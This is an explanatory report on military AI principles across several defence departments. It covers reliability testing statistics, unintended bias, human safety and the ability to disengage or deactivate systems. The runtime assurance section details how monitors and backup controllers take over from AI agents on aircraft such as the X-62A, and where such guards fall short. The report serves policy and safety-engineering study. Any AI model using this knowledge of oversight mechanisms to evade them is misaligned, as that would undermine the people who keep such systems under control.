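# Defence department principles for military AI: reliability, impartiality, human safety and deactivation

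## What the principles say and what force they have

Defence departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in surveillance video, support planning, predict when vehicles will need repair and run personnel services. Since 2020 several of them have published short lists of principles, each of which briefly states a property that the department says its AI must have. The US Department of Defense adopted its list in 2020. NATO and Singapore followed in 2021 and Britain in 2022, according to Liivoja's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025). Australia's defence department has since issued its own list.

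Four of the properties concern how a system behaves once people depend on it. Reliability is the probability that a system performs correctly within its defined use, meaning the tasks and conditions for which officials have tested and approved it. Impartiality, in these lists, mostly means freedom from unintended bias, meaning systematic error that falls more heavily on some people, places or objects than the designers intended. Human safety means protecting a force's own personnel, its allies and civilians from accidental harm. The fourth property is the ability to stop a system. Disengagement halts the system's current action or hands back control but leaves the system usable, while deactivation switches off the system or one of its functions.

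### AI-enabled systems and ordinary software

An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle or software tool in which a trained model does part of the work, though the rest may be conventional. A well-known example is Maven, which the US defence department set up in 2017. Its models detect and identify objects in imagery and video so that analysts can turn to whatever looks unusual. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

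An earlier GAO report with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains how such systems differ from ordinary software. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as one that turns the text of an overdue invoice red every time. To build a model that recognises submarines, developers don't write the rule themselves. They choose a learning algorithm and feed it a large set of images in which people have already labelled the submarines. Staff then check the model's answers and, where it errs, change the algorithm or train it further.

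The result is an uncertain prediction, and two nearly identical inputs can produce different outputs. Performance also depends on how closely the world resembles the training data. GAO gives the example of a maintenance model that was trained on data from vehicles in the desert and may do worse on vehicles elsewhere. When a model goes wrong, there is often no faulty line of code for engineers to find. In its 2024 directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) warns staff that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour, even in the conditions a system was designed for. Some errors are also hard to notice. For example, a language model's wrong answer may be plausible enough to lead an operator into a poor decision.

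AI and autonomy are different, although public debate often treats them as the same. A model that sorts job applications is AI but controls nothing, and some machines that act without an operator contain no trained model. The American principles cover every use of AI, from weapons to office work, while Directive 3000.09, the department's best-known directive in this field, covers autonomy in weapon systems. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that the directive also governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, so both the principles and the directive apply to those weapons.

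### Principles, directives and contracts

A principle on its own names a property but leaves open how much of it is enough, who has to demonstrate it and what happens when a system falls short. Liivoja describes the American, British, NATO and Singaporean lists as legally non-binding guidance. He also doubts that the word "ethical" in some of the titles refers to any coherent ethical theory, and considers some of the principles closer to prudence. The law may still govern the same conduct. For example, a force that fields a system capable of killing civilians has to assess that danger under international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whether or not a principle repeats the duty.

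A directive binds people inside the department. In the United States, directives belong to a numbered series of formal issuances, including instructions and manuals, that set out what named offices must do. For example, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) "implements policy, assigns responsibilities, and provides procedures" for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning testing under realistic conditions of use.

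JSP 936 has a similar role in Britain. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. All five British principles contain a "must", which makes them firmer than anything in the American list. Each major branch of the ministry has to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's top officials. The requirements still allow some leeway. The MOD cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished in November 2024. Teams that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

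The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) also uses "must". At each stage of a capability's life, one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is accountable for its use and outcomes. The department requires a written record whenever that duty passes to someone else.

A contract requirement binds the company that supplies the model or system. An official who wants the company to deliver a certain detection rate or a working off switch has to write it into the contract, because a principle on the department's website does not bind the company. A statute binds the department itself, and a Secretary of Defense cannot set it aside by memorandum.

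### How the American list arose

The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, first developed the principles and published its proposal in October 2019. The Department of Defense's February 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, says the Board's work took 15 months. The supporting document to the Board's *AI Principles* gives 12 months, but counts from after the initial tasking, which may explain the difference. In that time the Board held two public listening sessions, three sessions with groups of AI experts, two practical exercises with department leaders and staff, and 13 meetings of an informal working group that included partner countries.

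The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles by memorandum on 21 February 2020, and officials presented them to reporters on 24 February. Both dates circulate as the date of adoption. The Department of Defense (2021) restated the principles the following year in a second memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. In brief, they are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
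- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that can stand an audit.
- Reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

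The department edited the Board's draft before adopting it, mostly in ways that loosen the duties. The Board had proposed that human beings remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, and the adopted text drops "outcomes". It also replaces "avoid" with "minimize" in the sentence on bias and omits the Board's reference to "human or automated" shutdown. One edit widens a duty, because the Board's sentence on bias covered only bias that would inadvertently harm persons, and the adopted sentence has no such limit.

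The Board also wrote that some of the five principles might override others depending on context, so it did not intend them as absolute rules. The British directive similarly tells teams that they will almost always have to balance one principle against another.

### The lists compared

The table compares five of the published lists on the four properties. The American, British and Australian entries come from the official texts. The NATO and Singapore entries are the short labels Liivoja uses to compare their principles, so a gap in those rows means only that no label corresponds to the property.

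| List | Reliability | Impartiality | Human safety | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Department of Defense) | "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing and assurance within them | "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | No separate principle; safety is one of the things to test under "Reliable" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" |
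| United Kingdom (MOD) | "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Those responsible must mitigate "unexpected or unintended biases or harms" | "Human-centricity": staff must assess and consider effects on humans; the bias principle also covers harms | Absent from the five principles |
| Australia (Australian Department of Defence) | "perform reliably against well-defined use cases" | "detection, correction and mitigation of unintended bias" | "Human-centric": staff must consider impact on humans; the bias principle also covers unintentional harm | Absent; the nearest words are "provisions for the risk of failure" |
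| NATO (Liivoja) | "reliability" | "bias mitigation" | No corresponding label | "governability" |
| Singapore (Liivoja) | "reliable", "robust" | No corresponding label | "safe" | No corresponding label |

Reliability is the only one of the four that every list names. The lists differ most on deactivation, which the American list spells out and the British and Australian lists omit. The body of JSP 936 partly fills this gap. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the MOD requires staff to take it out of use until the appropriate level has reviewed it. The American principle instead applies to design, so engineers have to build in the ability to switch a system off.

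The American list has no separate principle on human safety, although the word "safety" appears under "Reliable". The British and Australian lists each have a principle about effects on people, but it requires officials to assess and consider those effects, which is a different duty from preventing accidents. The three official texts are most alike on bias. All of them refer to *unintended* bias, and none mentions political or ideological slant, which entered American policy later and separately.

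A short list also does not necessarily mean that a country neglects what the list omits. The United States, unlike NATO, has no separate principle of lawfulness, yet its defence department accepts that the law binds it. Liivoja reads Singapore's principles as focusing more narrowly on managing risk, which would explain why there are fewer of them.

### The 2021 memorandum

The American principles have rested on memoranda from the start. In the second one, dated 26 May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and set out six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice, a programme the department calls Responsible AI. The first tenet is governance, with oversight at every level of the department. Another, "warfighter trust", covers training, and testing that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback. Two deal with acquisition, one through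 tools and guidance for the whole life of a product and the other by writing Responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems. The fifth is cooperation with allies, industry and universities, and the sixth is a workforce with the necessary skills.

The memorandum applies the principles to AI "of any scale", for both warfighting and business, and it contains orders with deadlines. The Department of Defense gave its components 14 days to name representatives to a working council, and gave the council 150 days to produce a final plan. But the memorandum is addressed to senior leaders and is not an instruction in the department's formal series. It contains no procedure for showing that a system is reliable or governable, no threshold to meet and no consequence for missing one. The 150 days ended in October 2021, and the plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation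 Pathway*, is dated June 2022. It divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort, according to GAO, and left most of the execution to the department's components.

A Secretary or Deputy Secretary can issue a memorandum quickly and without Congress, and a successor can withdraw or override it in the same way.

### After the January 2026 strategy

The department has called itself the Department of War since a 2025 presidential order, but formally changing its name requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). In autumn 2026, it also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is in charge of AI, to the Super Intelligence Office.

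On 9 January 2026 the Secretary signed a new AI strategy, also issued as a memorandum. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) does not mention or rescind the 2020 principles. Nine months later GAO auditors still described Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles", and they treated the strategy as the latest in a line of guidance documents. The department's website now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection, with a warning that some of the information may be outdated, but archiving the announcement does not repeal the principles. On this evidence the principles remained formally in force.

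The strategy affects the principles' practical standing. Under the heading of "clarifying" Responsible AI, the Secretary redefined the term to mean models without ideological "tuning" and without supplier usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. The Secretary then ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. The order covers the *Pathway* and any other guidance that officials wrote to implement the principles.

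The strategy also sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, and it lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A requirement that rests only on the 2020 and 2021 memoranda is non-statutory, so the board could waive it. The Secretary also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

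The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires national security agencies to assure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines all four terms. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. These requirements are similar to the department's "Reliable" and "Governable" principles. The memorandum has no close equivalent to "Equitable", because it forbids agencies to embed ideological bias but has no provision on unintended bias.

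The President also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and told the Secretary to revise all relevant policies to fit the memorandum and review them every year. The five principles can be rewritten at each review. An outsider could not use the memorandum to stop a rewrite in court, because it disclaims any enforceable right against the government.

### Senate bill S.4697

Only Congress could prevent the principles from being changed by memorandum. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill to do this, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S.4697), on 8 June 2026. The Senate read it twice and referred it to the Committee on Armed Services.

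The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets or courses of action. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select or engage targets after activation without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets a human operator has already selected. The design, testing, purchase and use of AI in both kinds would have to be consistent with the department's principles and with the 2022 *Pathway*. Three senior officials would jointly verify this before development of a weapon begins and again before it is fielded. Several categories, among them semi-autonomous weapons that cannot operate autonomously and some supervised defences against incoming attacks, would be exempt from this advance review but would still have to meet the design rules.

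The definitions section matters most for the status of the principles because it fixes both documents "as in effect on January 1, 2025", a year before the new strategy. The Secretary could still revise the list, after making the revision public 30 days ahead, but weapons covered by the bill would have to satisfy the older wording. Two versions could then be in use at once, a statutory one for these weapons and a departmental one for everything else, from logistics software to personnel tools.

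The bill would also add some of the detail the principles lack. The CDAO would have to write "concrete, testable requirements" for them, and each weapon would need clear procedures for trained operators to activate, terminate and disable all its functions. None of this binds the department unless the bill becomes law, and the bill will lapse if it is still pending when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

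## Reliability: defined uses and proof of performance

The American and British texts attach different obligations to the word "reliable". The US Department of Defense promises to test and assure its systems, while the UK Ministry of Defence requires its staff to show that a system works. Neither text specifies how often a system may fail.

### What the texts require

In its 2019 draft, the Defense Innovation Board wanted each system to have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" and the U.S. Department of Defense to test the system's "safety, security, and robustness" within that domain. The sentence the department adopted, published in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, has "explicit, well-defined uses" and "safety, security, and effectiveness" instead. The department did not explain either change in the release.

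A domain of use includes conditions as well as tasks. For a model that spots vehicles, the conditions might be daylight, open country and one type of camera. A reader could take "uses" to mean only the task of spotting vehicles, which leaves the conditions open. The second change, from robustness to effectiveness, is more substantial. Effectiveness is how well a system does its job. The MOD defines robustness as the ability to handle inputs outside the intended design and respond appropriately. A system can be highly effective on the inputs its designers planned for and have very little robustness. Testers who work from the adopted sentence still have to examine safety, so they can't ignore a dangerous response to an unexpected input, but the sentence no longer requires them to look for such inputs.

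The British principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The longer official definition is reprinted in *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training card for project teams that the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, helped to produce. Under that definition, systems must be "suitably reliable" and perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters", which staff must keep reviewing as a system learns or moves to a new context. The MOD's directive JSP 936 also requires teams to set performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Teams must also define and demonstrate how the system responds to reasonably foreseeable inputs outside its design.

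The American sentence makes systems "subject to testing and assurance", which describes a process. Assurance normally means documented evidence that a system is good enough for its use, so the sentence implies a passing result but does not state one, as the British principle does. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a different change. It recommends that the department align its term "reliable" with the draft definition of reliability from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, so that the whole government would use the same terms.

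### Why reliability needs a defined use

A reliability figure is incomplete without the conditions it applies to. Suppose a detector finds 98% of vehicles in clear weather and 60% in fog. It will find about 94% in a region with fog on one day in ten, but the same detector will find only 79% on a coast where half the days are foggy. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different defined uses. An official who approves the system for "vehicle detection" has also approved it for the foggy coast, perhaps without noticing.

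Engineers call this kind of change distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a model receives in service differ from its training data, as in GAO's example of the maintenance model from the desert. Training does not determine how the model will respond to patterns that were absent from the data, but the model still produces an answer, often with a high confidence score. An operator may therefore be unable to tell a sound detection from a guess.

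Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that a target-recognition model in a combat system may excel in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage. A new sensor can also make the model fail, even when the scene is unchanged, because a camera with a different resolution or colour balance alters every image. Mechanical parts tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, but it is hard even to identify the conditions in which a model stops working well.

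Enemy behaviour is the most difficult source of shift because, unlike fog, it is deliberate. An opponent who learns that netting or paint defeats a detector will use more of it. A failure rate measured on last year's vehicles is then poor evidence of the rate on this year's, however many vehicles the testers included.

The MOD ties reliability to a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. Staff must not expect the system to be reliable outside those conditions. They must define the operating context, tell risk owners and operators what it is, and limit the system's behaviour, for example by area, time or function. These limits make the risk easier to quantify because testers need to cover only what lies within them.

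Defining a system's domain helps only if someone notices when the system leaves it. The Defense Innovation Board wanted systems in high-risk work to detect when they had left their domain and then either refer the case to a human operator or halt. For models that keep learning in service, the Board also suggested automatically testing them on hypothetical cases for bias, brittleness and distribution shift. It acknowledged that a model making predictions from a constant stream of new data may have no known correct answers to compare with, in which case nobody can tell whether its reliability has changed.

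### How many trials are enough

Once officials have defined the system's use, they can work out how many trials it takes to show that the system meets a reliability target. The simplest test plan allows no failures. Let R be the target reliability, for example 0.99, and let n be the number of trials. If the system's true reliability were exactly R and the trials were independent, the chance that all n succeed would be R^n.

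A clean run is convincing only if a system that falls short of the target would be unlikely to produce one by luck. Testers therefore choose a confidence level C, often 95%, and require that the chance of such luck be no more than 1 − C:

R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient number of trials is therefore

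n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.07. For 99.9% reliability, the same calculation gives 2,995 trials. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate that officials will accept, so cutting that rate tenfold requires about ten times as many trials.

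The 95% confidence level means that a system with reliability below the target would pass this test less than 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

If the plan allows one failure, the chance of passing by luck is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one. Testers then need the smallest n for which R^n + n(1 − R)R^(n−1) is no more than 1 − C. The table gives the results at 95% confidence.

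| Target reliability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

One failure thus raises the number of trials needed by more than half, from 299 to 473. If testers see one failure in 299 trials and run no more, their confidence in 99% reliability drops from 95% to about 80%. Deciding afterwards to run another 174 trials doesn't restore it to 95%. A plan that accepts either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473 gives a substandard system two chances to pass, which lowers the real confidence to about 92%, so testers have to fix the rule in advance.

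Good systems can also fail the test. A system with a true reliability of 99.9% fails only a tenth as often as the 99% target permits, but it still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A team under schedule pressure will be tempted to dismiss that failure as a fluke, or to fix the model and carry on counting. But a retrained model is a different model, and trials of the old one are no longer direct evidence about it, so strictly the count has to restart from zero.

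All these figures hold only if the trials are independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, but if they show the same truck in the same light, they are much closer to one trial than to 300. Repeated flights over one test range, with the same vehicles parked in the same places, have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The trials also have to represent the defined use. Suppose testers run 300 trials without a failure, 15 of them in fog. They can be 95% confident that the system is at least 99% reliable in that mix of weather. For fog alone, the 15 trials show only about 82% reliability at the same confidence. If a commander needs 99% in fog, the testers need 299 trials in fog without a failure. Showing the same reliability in each of four conditions would take almost 1,200 trials.

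Browne and Bailey accept that safety-critical functions may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and that this takes time and money. They contrast such repeated testing with the Technology Readiness Levels on which the Pentagon has long relied, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven operation). A model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, after a single field demonstration and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Few programmes can fly thousands of real sorties, and simulation makes such large numbers of trials affordable. But a simulated foggy morning counts as a trial only if it affects the model as real fog would, and testers have to check that in real fog.

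Reliability is harder to prove when a system combines models. If one model finds a vehicle and a second classifies it, and each is 99% reliable, both will be right about 98% of the time if their errors are unrelated. Their errors are often related, however, because the same blurred image can mislead both models. The Defense Innovation Board conceded that testing layered systems adequately "may in fact be impossible", because they can meet so many combinations of circumstances.

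### Language models

Language models are harder to test this way for several reasons. One is that they usually generate each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one a minute later. Testers therefore need to ask each question more than once, whereas they need to show an image only once to a detector whose answer never varies for the same input.

The trial count still works, but only for average reliability. If testers draw 299 questions at random from the defined use, ask each once and get 299 right answers, they have shown 99% average reliability. But the model may get a particular question wrong every third time. To show that the model answers one particular question correctly 99% of the time, testers would have to ask that question 299 times. Doing this for a hundred important questions would take 29,900 trials.

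In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, which vary the names, order or layout but keep the logic and difficulty the same. The researchers ran every question six times on each model, without tools, and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

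That measure penalises occasional errors heavily. A model that answers a question correctly in five runs out of six scores 83% on the ordinary measure, but the chance that four runs picked at random from those six are all correct is one in three. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to be right all 16 times, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap widens further down the table. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries, 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 63.0% on the strict measure, 29.4 points behind.

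If every try were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time, would have got 16 in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues found that about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from answers that varied between runs. Yet failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the other three versions in its group. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the nearly identical ones. A tester therefore learns more from 300 different questions than from 300 repeats of one, and can't assume that success on one wording carries over to another.

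These percentages are not failure rates for military work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of everyday requests. The human testers, who worked without tools, answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Still, errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, which is discouraging for a force that wants a general-purpose model to read imagery.

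Reliability also depends on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strict measure at high reasoning effort, where it worked at length before answering, and 63.1% at low effort. An operator who lowers the effort to get faster answers therefore changes the system's reliability, so the defined use should specify the setting. The model itself can also change. During the study, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Any trials a customer had run on Gemini 3.5 Flash would have tested a model the customer no longer had.

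All this works only if testers can recognise a failure. Kelly and colleagues could use short questions with set answers, and even then they relied on another language model to mark the responses. Military staff also want help with plans and intelligence assessments, which have no set answers. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as a successful trial of a campaign plan other than carrying it out in war. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, accepts validated reliability as a standard for classifiers that identify enemy vehicles, since people can in principle check an identification and retrain a faulty model, but it treats language models in intelligence analysis and planning as a different challenge.

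### Runtime assurance

Where testing can't establish that a model will always work as intended, engineers can limit the effects of its failures. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the system's state and the model's commands, and a simpler controller takes over when the system nears a safety limit. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup controller, which are small enough to analyse, but don't have to prove anything about the model's internals. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) cites a fielded example, the F-35's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control of the aircraft to keep it from flying into the ground.

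In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a more gradual version, which they tested with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, a backup manoeuvre (here a level 180-degree turn) and, for each limit, a formula whose value stays positive while the aircraft is safe.

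Many times a flight, the computer predicts what would happen if the backup turn began at that moment. It finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, including whether the aircraft could complete the turn, and calls this margin h. It then mixes two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks towards zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how close to the limit the intervention begins. Under the stated assumptions, Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in the safe region stays in it, whatever the pilot or an AI agent commands.

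In September 2024 the team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and reported that all 14 succeeded. In one, they set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet and told the pilot to try to fly through both. In another, they limited the load to between 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more. The measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. This overshoot can't happen in the simplified equations, which treat the aircraft as a point and ignore wind. A proof about the equations applies to the aircraft only as far as the equations are accurate, so designers have to set the limits with some margin.

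In those flights the guard supervised a human pilot, so they are evidence that it works under deliberate provocation but not that it works with an AI agent in control. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, came closer to that by applying runtime assurance, with limits on position and velocity, to neural-network controllers on drones that stood in for spacecraft. AI agents have also flown the X-62A. According to The Air Current, an older set of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits on that aircraft. Aerospace America reported that in one series of missile-evasion tests the crew served as the backup controller, taking over whenever an agent exceeded its safety parameters.

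The Air Force addressed the problem again in April 2026. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, and that a parallel programme tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

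Runtime assurance suits limits that an instrument can measure, such as altitude, speed, load and position. No comparable instrument can detect that an object the model has labelled a tank is really a bus. A guard could keep an armed drone inside its permitted area for the whole mission even if the drone misidentified everything there. For the same reason, a planning assistant has no obvious equivalent of the level turn. Runtime assurance limits one kind of failure, but trials are still needed to establish reliability at the task itself.

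Continuous learning is also hard to reconcile with the way defence departments approve weapons. The Defense Innovation Board noted that continuously learning systems would need on-board verification while running, and warned that this might have "substantial policy implications" for systems that require weapons reviews. Reviewers ordinarily approve a weapon before use, but runtime checks produce some of the evidence only once it is in use.

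### The dispute over acceptable failure rates

Trial counts and guards both depend on a number that the principles don't supply. British officials heard this objection during drafting. The minutes of the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* for 1 March 2021 record that panel member Nick Colosimo, of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, wanted the principles to state acceptable thresholds for the likelihood and impact of a problem. Officials would weigh these against the military need for the particular use. Officials had also asked whether the reliability principle should mention safety or trust. Another member, Darrell Jaya-Ratnam of DIEM Analytics, opposed including trust because it is hard to quantify and demonstrate. The panel could only advise, and the ministry published its principles the following year without any thresholds.

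There is a good case for leaving out numerical thresholds. The same five principles cover weapons and office software, so any single figure would be too strict for the software or too lax for the weapons. Browne and Bailey argue that a model's 5% error rate in ideal conditions may or may not be tolerable, depending on whether the model controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. The Defense Innovation Board suggested that a system that puts no life, well-being or property at risk might need no assurance at all.

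But this is an argument against one universal number, and Colosimo's proposal tied the thresholds to the use. Without a stated figure, "acceptable" means whatever the responsible team accepts. That team usually wants its system in service, and it may choose the figure after seeing the results. Publishing a few bands, with a maximum failure rate and a minimum confidence level for each class of risk, would have left room for judgement about which band applies and let outsiders see when a system had missed its target.

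British guidance sets a comparative standard for reliability rather than a numerical one. *Measuring Reliability*, another of the training cards, says that an AI system must at a minimum perform as reliably as the people or older systems it replaces, and that combat may demand a much higher standard than training. JSP 936 is more tentative, saying that where existing targets remain acceptable, it "may be appropriate" to show performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The American board had also recommended that the US defence department develop benchmarks for AI performance, including comparisons with human performance.

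The comparison is concrete, but somebody first has to measure the humans on the same task in the same conditions. If analysts miss 2% of vehicles, a team needs 149 trials without a miss to show that a model misses no more than that, and more if the human figure is an estimate from a small sample. The word "globally" also permits trade-offs, because a model could match the analysts' overall error rate while making quite different errors. In a test by Kelly and colleagues, categories that people found hard tended to be easy for models, and the reverse. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. Staff who have learned over the years where a tired analyst makes mistakes would have to learn a new set of weak points.

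The number of mistakes also depends on volume. An analyst who examines 100 images a day with a 1% error rate makes one mistake a day. A model with the same error rate that examines 10,000 makes 100, so a model that is "as reliable as a human" can still produce many more wrong reports for commanders.

Writers also disagree about which failure rate should count. Nathan Wood, writing in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, objects to critics who judge autonomous weapons by the reliability of the machine alone, and argues that a full assessment has to include the institutions and operations around it. If a detector raises a false alarm in 5% of cases and an operator catches nine in ten of those, false alarms get through in only 0.5% of cases. That rate holds only if the operator keeps checking, and Browne and Bailey note that people who work with military automation have sometimes trusted it blindly.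 An operator who has watched the detector get 200 vehicles right may well stop looking closely at the next one, and the combined failure rate then rises back towards 5%.

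## Impartiality: unintended bias and ideological neutrality

A system can meet its overall reliability target while most of its errors affect one region or one group of people. The "Equitable" principle of 2020 is meant to address this. Since 2025, the US government's "Unbiased AI Principles" have also required the language models it buys to be politically neutral. The two requirements cover different systems and need different tests, but their shared vocabulary makes them easy to confuse, and steps towards one can look like a breach of the other.

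### The "equitable" principle

The adopted principle is broader than the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft, which covered only bias that harms people. The draft probably would not have applied to a maintenance model that keeps misjudging one make of truck, but the adopted principle does.

Computer scientists usually call this subject fairness. The Board avoided that word because the department has a mantra that fights should not be fair. The department wants an unfair advantage over any adversary, which the Board believed would help deter war.

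The Board also wrote that "not all bias is bad". It wanted systems "appropriately biased" towards finding certain enemy combatants, with as little effect as possible on civilians. A detector built to find one type of enemy tank and ignore everything else is biased on purpose, so the principle does not apply to it.

According to the Board, the principle might matter more in offices than in combat, since the department already intends to harm its adversaries where that is lawful and ethical. Its main example was software that selects people for promotion, which may repeat the flaws in the past decisions it learns from. Amazon had recently dropped an experimental recruitment model that favoured men, apparently because most of the applications in its ten years of training data came from men. The Board also cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho's automated tool for allocating disability benefits,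 which relied on flawed data, contained statistical errors and produced disproportionate results for different populations. The Board acknowledged that this tool may have been a plain formula rather than AI. It recommended that the department check where its data come from, set expiry dates for personal data and let personnel dispute a model's assessment of them.

The Board's reasoning about combat is less convincing, because civilians are among the people most exposed to a targeting system's unintended errors, and the department does not intend to harm them.

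The British principle on "bias and harm mitigation" goes further than the American one in two ways. First, under JSP 936, the MOD requires teams to analyse the data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that may cause harm, and to plan how to monitor and mitigate that harm, including as systems "learn, change or are redeployed". Second, teams must also consider and mitigate the ethical harms of intentional bias. The designers of the tank detector would therefore have to ask who else drives vehicles that look like the tank, which the American sentence does not require.

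### How bias enters a military system

Several governments have raised the issue at the United Nations. Nine of them, including Germany, Canada and Mexico, jointly warned that systems built on data reproduce existing inequalities. But the outcome documents of the UN talks on autonomous weapons do not reflect this concern, according to a 2024 fact sheet from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

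The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* in August 2025. The study draws on a literature review, interviews with five experts and a workshop held in Stockholm in February 2025. The 15 participants came from governments, industry, universities, civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They worked through hypothetical cases involving autonomous weapons and decision support systems, which are tools that inform a human's targeting decision. The study offers expert judgement on how bias could cause harm, but it contains no measured error rates from fielded systems, so it can't show how often such harm occurs.

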